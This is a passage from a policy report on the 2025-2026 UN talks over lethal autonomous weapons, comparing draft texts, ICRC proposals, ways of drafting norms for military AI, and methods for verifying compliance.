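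His dilemma was real, but the outcome still favours the states that objected. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version removes references to design and development. The December version had required states to take its prohibitions and other measures into account at both stages. The remaining text deals mainly with use, like the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, which did not stop states from keeping gas weapons.

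The agreed text probably kept one provision that applies to the earlier stages, since the draft on the last evening still called for legal reviews of new weapons. But each state conducts its own reviews, so the provision constrains development only as far as that state's own lawyers do.

### Effects nobody can anticipate or limit

The most useful prohibition in the December text is on using lethal autonomous weapons systems "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

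Suppose a commander wants to send radar-hunting drones over a port. He can limit their effects by programming them to stay inside the harbour, but he can't anticipate whether they will hit a naval radar or the one that guides merchant ships. Now suppose he sends a drone that he knows will circle over the town until it finds a target or runs out of fuel. He can anticipate the danger, but he can't limit it because he can't recall the drone. The rule forbids both attacks, though it might allow the same drones over an empty desert.

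Much of this is existing law, since Additional Protocol I already bans attacks whose effects an army can't limit as the law requires. The word "anticipated" makes it more explicit that a commander who doesn't know what his weapon will do can't defend himself by pointing out that it happened to hit only soldiers.

The rule covers some but not all effects that go beyond what was authorised, because it refers only to what IHL requires. For example, a strike on a lawful target outside the authorised area wouldn't necessarily breach it.

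This provision very probably stayed in the text through the last night of negotiations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies it as paragraph 32 of the July draft and calls it essential. Afterwards, neither Human Rights Watch nor France listed it among the provisions that had been removed, and France said that the report contained clear prohibitions.

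The December text also listed practical measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over a LAWS:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can make by itself;
- make sure that the system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person's intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
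- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A careful authorisation already contains the first of these measures. The third resembles the 1907 rule on drifting mines, although the text sets no deadline comparable to that rule's one-hour limit.

It is less clear what happened to the limits on duration, area and number of attacks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption, Italy welcomes measures that make human judgement and control concrete, while Panama regrets gaps in the guidance on how to do so. These statements could both be accurate if the group kept some of the limits and cut the others.

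The rule on self-modification seems to have disappeared from the text in the final hours. On the last evening, Türkiye was still putting on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allowed autonomous functions, such as navigation or self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the missing elements. The United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified systems.

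This clause should have been kept. An authorisation is only useful if the weapon keeps to the limits the commander approved, and the clause addressed weapons that rewrite those limits. The rule on effects still helps, since a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that may change its own target list. But he could argue that he had anticipated them well enough, and the December wording would have ruled out that argument.

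### The three versions side by side

The last column of the table shows the adopted report as participants and scholars have quoted or described it.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those that can identify, select and engage a target, even if an army can use them without killing | A characterisation that the ICRC urged states not to narrow | Those capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
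| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Very probably kept |
| Manufacture, acquisition and transfer of unlawful LAWS | States "shall refrain" | Still included | Removed |
| Limits on target type, duration, area and number of attacks | Included | Specific measures on human control | Unclear |
| System changes its own mission parameters | Not without human intervention, if significant | Still in the draft on 4 September | Absent, according to France |
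| Use only against military objects | Included | Removed | No sign that it returned |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not named | Required | Removed |

The text did not narrow steadily on the four requirements in the last row. Human Rights Watch lists their removal among the ways states watered the text down. That is true of the July draft, but the December text did not name them, so on this point the group ended roughly where it had been nine months earlier.

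A predictable weapon behaves as its users expect, and a reliable one seldom fails. Investigators can reconstruct what a traceable weapon did, and with an explainable one they can also find out why. An image-recognition system can be predictable and reliable but hard to explain. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not accept these four words as agreed terms of IHL. The report instead requires that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect. Traceability is probably the most serious loss, because captured wreckage from Ukraine seldom shows whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

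Human Rights Watch also identifies the removal of references to ethical considerations and to international law as a whole. The December text required only "due regard" for ethical considerations, so an army could have complied by adding a paragraph to a manual. The legal change is more important, because the text now refers only to IHL. In den Bosch described the result slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. On either description, the text offers little protection to someone facing an armed police robot in a country at peace.

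### Control, directly or indirectly

The group agreed that LAWS need human judgement and control to comply with the law. The United States highlighted this as one of two achievements, and Human Rights Watch also counts it as a gain.

Italy's delegate explained that people can exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A gunner who can stop Phalanx mid-burst exercises it directly, while a crew that launches a Harpy and then stops monitoring it could claim to have exercised it indirectly, by choosing the area, the time and the type of radar to attack beforehand. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

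Some flexibility is unavoidable, since a requirement of constant direct control would ban the Harpy and every drone that loses its link. But "indirectly" can cover almost anything that a person once programmed. How much control the wording requires in practice depends on the limits on area, duration and targets, and the fate of those limits is unclear.

### What the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC supported the July draft and considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It also proposed two additions, because it thought the text otherwise mostly restated existing law.

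The first would ban the development and use of LAWS triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording evidently comes from the Mine Ban Convention, which defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender. It also warns that police could end up using them, and that armed groups could acquire or misuse them. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at a matching shape can't judge whether there are alternatives.

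The second addition would restrict LAWS to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank keeps that status, whereas the civilian bus in the ICRC's example carries soldiers in the morning but is carrying commuters again by the time a weapon detects it. The ICRC noted that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained this restriction, although the December version used the looser phrase "military objects".

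This second proposal would restrict armies more than it first appears to. Soldiers in Ukraine move much of their food and ammunition in ordinary vans and pickups, which become lawful targets when used this way. Under the ICRC's rule, a pilot could still attack such a van, but a drone searching by itself could not. Military planners would regard that as a serious loss, though drones are most likely to kill civilians when searching for the kinds of vehicles civilians drive.

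Neither addition appears in any account of the adopted report. Switzerland and Panama later regretted that central elements were missing, and Panama mentioned the protection of war victims.

### Why some states wanted less

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. In its view, IHL already applies in full, LAWS can reduce the harm war does, and each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It wanted a new mandate for the GGE as a forum for discussion.

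The United States delegate asked for several more years of work, more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states already do. A March Reuters report carried by ThePrint lists the United States and Russia among the states that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. India also wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising a technology.

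Some governments don't see a treaty based on the text as harmless, even if existing law suffices and the text mainly restates it. Türkiye, the United States and India are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so a treaty that repeated the Protocol's rules could impose duties that they have avoided since 1977. Türkiye's statement shows this concern. Türkiye accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only on the understanding that it reflects whatever obligations each state already has, and denied that those paragraphs describe settled customary law.

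Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much room for interpretation. Austria fears that each country will otherwise interpret them in its own way, and said that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the remaining disputes. Belgium argued in March that its commanders want a clear framework because they will answer for what goes wrong, and that engineers and manufacturers want one for the same reason. This argument has merit, because a commander who knows only that effects must be "limited" has to guess how long a drone may search, and a court may later disagree.

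The American request for time is partly reasonable, since nobody has settled how much a weapon's software can change before it needs a new legal review. But the group has met since 2017, and Human Rights Watch says the United States was one of the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The deleted clauses were meant to answer some of the questions the United States now wants to study.

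### Majorities in New York, consensus in Geneva

The General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Resolution 78/241 passed that December with 152 votes in favour and four against. A year later, resolution 79/62 passed with 166 in favour and three against. In October 2025 Austria and 20 other states sponsored a draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states supporting it. The United States changed its position and opposed it.

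These resolutions are not binding, but they make it harder to claim that only campaigners want new rules. Support for negotiations also grew quickly inside the CCW. Varella (2026), reporting for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, counted just over 40 states in favour when the March session opened. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were parties to the convention. After the September session the figure was 76, including 70 parties, who make up about 55% of the convention's membership.

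The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, so majority support for an option would not be enough to adopt it. Switzerland, South Africa and Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate. China asked for a mandate that everybody could accept. Panama suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it was only going to repeat its old discussions.

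At the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, seven states proposed a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument. They left the instrument's legal status open, so it could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a mixture. Switzerland had already said it could accept a mixture, though it prefers a binding treaty.

"Elaborate" goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements, but it is softer than "negotiate", the word treaty supporters had asked for. A state that opposes a treaty can accept it and spend two years arguing for a declaration instead. Leaving the status open is probably the only way to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, but it postpones the main disagreement until the end, when any one party could again block consensus.

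Supporters have one procedural alternative inside the convention. Panama pointed to Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. Supporters now have that majority on paper, but not the agreement of the states with the most advanced weapons. Russia and South Africa both warned against moving the subject to a forum outside the convention. Russia wants to keep the talks where it has a veto, while South Africa wants a negotiating mandate and thinks spreading the talks over several forums could deepen divisions.

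### Decision support, cyber agents and data centres

A targeting staff could use AI at almost every step of an attack without using a LAWS. Suppose software nominates an enemy formation, an officer approves it after 20 seconds, and drones then attack it. The software isn't a LAWS because it doesn't engage targets. The drones may not be LAWS either, because the officer has approved a specific group of targets. In den Bosch spoke of a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", and it is debatable whether quickly approving the software's choice counts as that. If it does, an army can take its drones outside the text by having a decision-support system choose the targets and an officer quickly approve them.

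The December text included a request that states prevent automation bias, but only among people who use LAWS. The rules do not cover decision support, where most AI now enters targeting, because the GGE's mandate is limited to emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with the wider talks on military AI. However, a broader mandate might have produced no text at all, given how hard it was to agree on weapons alone.

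Most cyber agents fall outside the text because they can't kill, but one that could wreck a turbine while its operators stand nearby is harder to classify. If in den Bosch is right that only capability matters, such an agent might fit the words about loss of life. Governments would reply that the CCW deals with conventional weapons and that a program isn't one. The December text supports them, since its definition opened with a bracketed phrase limiting it to the convention's scope. States also have a separate forum in New York for cyber operations, and few want to discuss the same agents in both places.

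The text does even less for data centres, because it regulates weapons rather than targets. The drones that struck Amazon's buildings in the Gulf were probably not LAWS, if people had entered the coordinates before launch, as is usual with such long-range drones. For weapons that do choose their own targets, the December text repeated the ban on attacking civilian objects but did not settle when a data centre stops being a civilian object. The ICRC's second addition would have avoided that question by ruling out nearly all attacks by such weapons on commercial data centres, which can become military objectives through their use but hardly ever by nature.

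## Drawing the line where civilian and military uses overlap

The Review Conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that states gave themselves two more years to make proposals, binding or optional. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Drafters could use the time to work out how to restrain a military use without restraining civilians who use the same technology.

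In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), relying on New York Times reporting, says the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI in low-power devices. Nvidia didn't design it specifically for weapons. People had programmed the drone to fly to the area, but its software reportedly chose the petrol station. A norm that covered the computer would also restrict companies that build delivery robots, but an army could still buy the parts and write the software if the norm covered only the finished weapon.

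### Eleven kinds of military AI

*Stop Saying 'AI'* (Wood et al., 2026) argues that much of the confusion comes from the term "AI". It covers so many technologies that a rule written for all of them is likely to be unworkable, and a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. The paper sorts military AI into eleven capabilities and lists the problems of each. The table gives a shortened version.

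| Capability | Examples | Main ethical and legal concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | MetaConstellation, Maven | Misidentified targets, privacy |
| Intelligence processing | Clearview, Primer | Faulty analysis, misidentification |
| Target nomination | Gospel, Lavender | Faulty analysis, strikes on the wrong target |
| Autonomous targeting | Harpy, the American LRASM anti-ship missile | Compliance with IHL, responsibility, human dignity |
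| Full mission autonomy | Ghost Bat, Kizilelma (uncrewed combat aircraft) | The same as for autonomous targeting |
| Swarming | Quantum Systems, in development | Human control and oversight |
| Predictive maintenance | Lufthansa Technik, PANDA | None listed |
| Front-line logistics | Israel Aerospace Industries, Rafael | Safety of civilians along the route |
| Strategy development | Gamebreaker, Ghostplay | Loss of skill, overreliance on numbers |
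| Policy navigation | GAMECHANGER | Loss of skill, weakened responsibility |
| Streamlining bureaucracy | Ask Sage, iFinder | Loss of skill, less critical thinking |

Several of these capabilities are hard to separate from civilian work. Aircraft maintenance is one example, since Lufthansa Technik services airliners. Gamebreaker, an American military research programme, trained AI on commercial games such as StarCraft II to find strategies that human commanders might overlook. A norm against developing AI for strategy could therefore affect game studios, which have little to do with war.

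Office software can also affect how an army fights. GAMECHANGER helps Pentagon staff search the department's policies. Wood and colleagues consider it fairly safe because staff mostly use it to find documents, not to write them. They warn that a language model summarising such policies might replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning, and that someone following the summary might then break the law. This risk is a good reason to test the software, but a restraint norm should not cover document searches.

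The taxonomy has no row for cyber operations. It also sorts systems by what they do, so it can't include data centres as targets. Wood and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and they didn't set out to decide which systems armies should use. But a drafter who relied on the taxonomy would overlook two of the four classes of operation a restraint norm might cover.

Some rows also combine systems with different faults. Clearview matches faces and may misidentify people from some ethnic groups more often than others. Primer analyses intercepted speech, so it is more likely to misinterpret a local dialect. The argument against using the term "AI" also applies, less strongly, to "intelligence processing".

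### A template with four blanks

Wood and colleagues also offer a template for policy writing. The writer first defines "AI" for the document by how engineers design or train the systems, then names the capability, the step in the work where people use it, and the arrangements for human control. A paper about target lists might say that it concerns data-trained systems that nominate people or buildings as targets, where staff use them to compile a strike list and an officer approves each entry.

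The third blank, the step in the work that the AI performs, is the most useful for separating civilian from military uses. The same language model can draft a supply officer's emails and rank targets, and only the step distinguishes the two uses. A norm that specifies the step could restrict target ranking without restricting email drafting.

The first blank is useful in a research paper but risky in a norm. If a norm covers only systems trained on data, an army could avoid it by replacing its trained model with a formula that an analyst wrote by hand, such as one that gives a person ten points for phoning a known militant and five for changing address often. The resulting list might be just as bad. The template also has no blank for the act that a norm forbids, such as use or transfer, or for effects and protected targets. Like Lundgren and Wood's modules for autonomous weapons, it works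 better as a drafter's checklist than as treaty language.

Other researchers want the definition to include the training method. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes policies built on a technical definition, because governments designed existing rules for weapons that follow fixed instructions. It notes that AI is already used in aircraft, ships, submarines and software that coordinates battles, and that its decisions are often hard to interpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that people could at least reconstruct the logic behind accidents with older air-defence systems. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained system will behave in conditions unlike its training, and there are now proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground combat and cities.

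Trained systems need different tests from untrained ones. But a weapon can be dangerous without any training, as landmines are, so a norm that covered only trained systems would miss some of the worst weapons.

### Assessing capabilities one at a time

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that states can't meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons as a class. Weapons are usually classified by munition, delivery method or purpose, whereas autonomy is something engineers can add to almost any weapon. A single weapon may also have many autonomous capabilities, from avoiding obstacles to choosing targets, and there is no obvious point at which adding one more makes a human-controlled weapon autonomous.

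One proposal is to create two kinds of database. A public international one would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developers of each military system would keep a longer record, probably secret, with eleven categories of information, including how the capability interacts with the rest of the system, what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment, and what training its users need.

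The worked example is facial recognition. The public entry would record that an army could use it to identify friendly soldiers, confirm that a particular person is in front of a weapon, search for that person in a crowd, or attack everyone who fits a description, such as people wearing glasses. The developer's record would cover whether the system can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise would fool it. It would also cover combinations with other technologies, because facial recognition that unlocks a phone becomes far more dangerous on an armed drone that can navigate by itself.

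This method handles dual-use technology well because it assesses how components are used together and doesn't condemn any of them individually. It borrows from aviation, where investigators look for the causes of a crash anywhere in an aircraft's life, including its design and maintenance. Armies have less reason than airlines to report faults, though. An airline benefits when a rival reports a faulty part, but an army that reports a fault tells its enemies how to defeat its weapon. Records kept secret for this reason would help a conscientious developer more than they would reassure a rival.

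The claim that autonomy can't define a class of weapons is too strong. The Mine Ban Convention defines its weapons by what sets them off, which is a function rather than a munition, a delivery system or a purpose. States could similarly define a class of weapons that select people as targets. Conn and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn that a norm limited to lethal autonomous weapons could overlook risky decision-support systems. Diplomats could use their databases to find what such a norm had left out, but someone would still have to decide what to forbid.

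### Four rules and six cases

A norm can describe what it covers by system type, function, effect or protected target. The comparison below is this report's own analysis, and it uses one simple rule of each kind:

- System type: no weapon or hacking tool may contain a trained AI model.
- Function: no system may attack a target that a person hasn't individually approved.
- Effect: nobody may use a system whose effects they can't anticipate and limit.
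- Protected target: nobody may damage or disable a hospital, a waterworks or a commercial data centre.

The effect rule resembles one that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, proposed in November. According to the Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, he called for a ban on systems whose workings and effects people can't adequately understand, foresee or control.

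In the table, a rule wrongly catches a case if it forbids something that stays within what a person authorised and puts few civilians at risk. It misses a case if it allows something that goes beyond the authorisation or puts many civilians at risk.

| Case | System type | Function | Effect | Protected target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Allows a hand-programmed gun, but wrongly catches it after an AI upgrade | Catches it wrongly | Allows it on the open sea; unclear in a busy harbour | Allows it |
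| A drone that finishes its attack after losing its link | Catches it wrongly if a trained model steers it | Allows it; unclear if the tracker switches to another vehicle by accident | Unclear, as it depends on who is near the vehicle | Allows it, but misses any harm to bystanders |
| A model that proposes 200 targets a day | Misses it, because a planning program is neither a weapon nor a hacking tool | Misses it, however brief the approval | Unclear, as planners can foresee the blast but not which entries are wrong | Misses mistakes about people and houses |
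| A cyber agent that spreads from a military network to a hospital's supplier | Catches it | Unclear, as states disagree about what counts as an attack | Catches it, though perhaps only after the harm | Unclear if the hospital itself keeps working |
| The same agent patching its owner's systems | Catches it wrongly | Allows it | Unclear, as a patch can have unexpected effects | Allows it |
| A strike on a shared data centre | Misses it if the missile contains no AI | Misses it, because a person chose the building | Unclear, as the attacker seldom knows who depends on the building | Catches it, even if the building is a lawful target |

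The system-type rule does worst. It treats the spreading agent and the patching agent alike because they are the same program, and it would stop a navy from improving the software in a gun that protects its sailors. Such upgrades may call for some caution, but testing them would be better than banning them. When the gun on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, engineers could compare the cloud with human-written criteria. A trained model might make the same mistake less often, but investigators would find its errors harder to explain.

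The function rule separates the two uses of the cyber agent better, but it depends on the definition of "attack", which is disputed. A rule about access to networks would avoid that dispute, though spies would oppose it. Under that rule, the agent could patch its owner's systems freely but could enter the supplier's network only with the supplier's permission or an officer's approval.

The effect rule gets none of the six cases clearly wrong, but it leaves something unclear in five of them. Even ordinary maintenance can have unforeseen effects. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. A strict reading of the rule might forbid an agent from installing a security update, although leaving the flaw unpatched could be more dangerous. A commander could also claim afterwards that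 he had anticipated and limited the effects as well as anybody could.

Protecting certain targets works best for the data centre, since the rule applies whether or not the missile that hits it contains AI. But the rule also forbids striking a data centre that runs a targeting system, which the law may allow. Drafters must also decide how far a hospital's protection extends beyond the hospital itself. A hospital depends on the company that runs its computers, which may in turn depend on a cloud provider that also serves an army. Protecting every supplier would cover a large part of the economy.

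None of the four rules properly covers the model that proposes 200 targets a day. One officer reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 144 seconds for each, while ten officers would have 24 minutes. The model is the same in both cases, so what matters is how many people check its output and what they check it against. In NV's *В ООН обсудят введение ограничений и запретов на автономное оружие*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks how much control is needed to ensure that an operator uses his own judgement instead of approving the machine's recommendations as a formality.

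More time wouldn't solve everything. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander sees. An officer with 24 minutes can reject a bad target, but he may never learn that the software ranked a safer one 201st. A norm for this case would have to regulate the review procedure, which corresponds to the "control arrangements" in Wood and colleagues' template. None of the four simple rules specifies these arrangements in enough detail.

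A state that must obey all four rules may do only what every one of them allows. Combining the rules misses fewer operations that the norm should cover, but it also wrongly forbids the gun, the drone and the patching agent, because at least one rule forbids each of them. Drafters would do better to drop the system-type rule and add exceptions to the other three, such as one for supervised guns that shoot at missiles.

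### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are the easiest things to verify, since satellites can photograph them. Governments could also count advanced chips, because only a few factories make them, but smuggling would leave gaps in the count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024.

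A count measures how much computing power a state has but not how the state uses it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor how developers train large models. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer would keep training records, which inspectors could use to confirm that the recorded training had produced those weights and followed the rules. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Shavit left ordinary consumer devices out of the system and described several parts of it as unsolved technical problems.

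In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one failed, another might still expose a violation. They considered only AI development and use involving thousands of high-end chips, and acknowledged that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

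Most of the six cases fall below that scale. A drone can run its tracking software on one small computer, and a program that ranks 200 targets a day may need only a few servers. The methods that Shavit and Baker et al. describe would be more useful for a limit on training very powerful models than for a rule about how an army uses a finished one.

A model's weights are easy to hide. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Even if inspectors had the file, they might not be able to tell what the model would do. Fujimoto and Benz consider research on reading a neural network's internal workings too immature to produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

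An army can also use a software update to change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. The German company Helsing has tested an AI system that flew a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a person on board to supervise, and fought a second Gripen flown by a pilot. A satellite photograph wouldn't show whether a pilot or the software was flying. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and later compare it with the fingerprint of the software in use, which would reveal any change. They would still have to trust that the army had shown them the program it used, and the fingerprint wouldn't show whether a change fixed a navigation fault or removed the need for a person's approval.

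Usually only a weapon's logs record the mode in which it was used, but its hardware can sometimes provide evidence. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly lacked the parts needed for remote piloting, which makes it unlikely that a person steered it into the petrol station. The missing parts alone wouldn't rule out a target that its crew had entered before launch. The case suggests a rule that examiners could partly check: any drone that searches for its own targets must carry a receiver for a recall signal. A missing receiver would be evidence of a breach, but a working one wouldn't prove compliance, since the crew might have ignored it or the enemy might have jammed it.

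For now, Fujimoto and Benz recommend considering confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They suspect it may be too early for formal arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from AI, private companies lead its development, and it may advance faster than diplomats can negotiate. Openness could help in cases inspectors can't check. For example, a navy could tell its neighbours where its guns operate automatically without revealing the software.

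Good verification doesn't guarantee a lasting agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, had detailed inspection arrangements but expired in February 2026. Drafters should still accept some rules that inspectors can't fully check, but they should expect states to follow those rules mainly when it suits them.

### One broad norm or several narrow ones

Supporters of a single broad norm can point to the gaps between narrower ones. For example, drones may fall outside the rules on autonomous weapons if a person takes 20 seconds to approve the software's suggestions. A broad norm could require commanders to keep any AI-enabled operation within the limits they had authorised, and it would apply at every stage. It would also cover inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

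This argument is getting stronger as the technology develops. According to CSIS, Ukraine and Russia have already fielded software that selects targets and directs force across many weapons. If one program coordinates drones, artillery and jamming, separate norms for each may not cover the decisions that matter most. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted in NV, calls the scope of the Geneva talks "very narrow" because it leaves out other battlefield uses of AI, such as compiling target lists.

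A single norm would also mean less work for small foreign ministries. Sweijs and Romansky found seven areas of focus in international initiatives on military AI, with overlaps and gaps between them, and described the field as already crowded. A country with two disarmament diplomats can't follow separate talks in Geneva and New York and a series of summits as closely as the United States can.

However, breadth has so far made military AI norms weaker. States have accepted general promises about training and oversight because such promises can be interpreted freely. A broad norm with stricter wording would give every government a reason to object, since one may depend on autonomous drones, another on cyber-espionage and a third on rapid targeting. Under a consensus rule, any objection could block the whole text.

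With several narrow norms, a failure to agree on target lists needn't prevent an agreement on nuclear launches, and each norm could use the kind of rule that suits it. A pledge on data centres could name protected targets, while one on cyber agents could forbid them to enter networks without approval. Wood and colleagues favour this piecemeal approach because different systems cause different problems. Narrow wording would also make it easier for a government to say exactly what a rival had done wrong.

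The danger is that states would agree only to norms that require little of them. France, for instance, rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones, over which a commander's control varies with the system and the circumstances. Banning only fully autonomous weapons could encourage armies to describe nearly everything they build as partially autonomous.

Narrow norms can still be ambitious, as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people shows. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that 163 states voted in the General Assembly in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with five against and nine abstentions. Many states are therefore willing to discuss demanding rules for one class of operation. No proposal for cyber agents or data centres has received nearly as much support.

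How much a norm should cover is a separate question from whether it should bind states. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticises a "ban or bust" mentality in which the only choice seems to be whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States argues that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update, and that they avoid creating different law for states that ratify a treaty and states that don't. The argument about speed is reasonable for software, but the United States weakened it by proposing a five-year process to write such rules.

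The CCW's structure is a compromise between one norm and several. It is a general convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers, and a state can join without accepting all of them. Governments could likewise agree on common definitions of authorisation, approval and recall, then write separate norms that use them. They would need a new framework, because the CCW doesn't suit cyber agents or data centres.

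Common definitions would close some gaps without requiring agreement on everything. If "approval" meant that a person had checked a target against information other than the software's recommendation, a hurried signature wouldn't count under either a norm on target lists or a norm on autonomous weapons. An army could then no longer use a software-generated target list to escape the rules on autonomous weapons. Governments that like the present ambiguity would probably resist that definition more than they would another general promise of human control.
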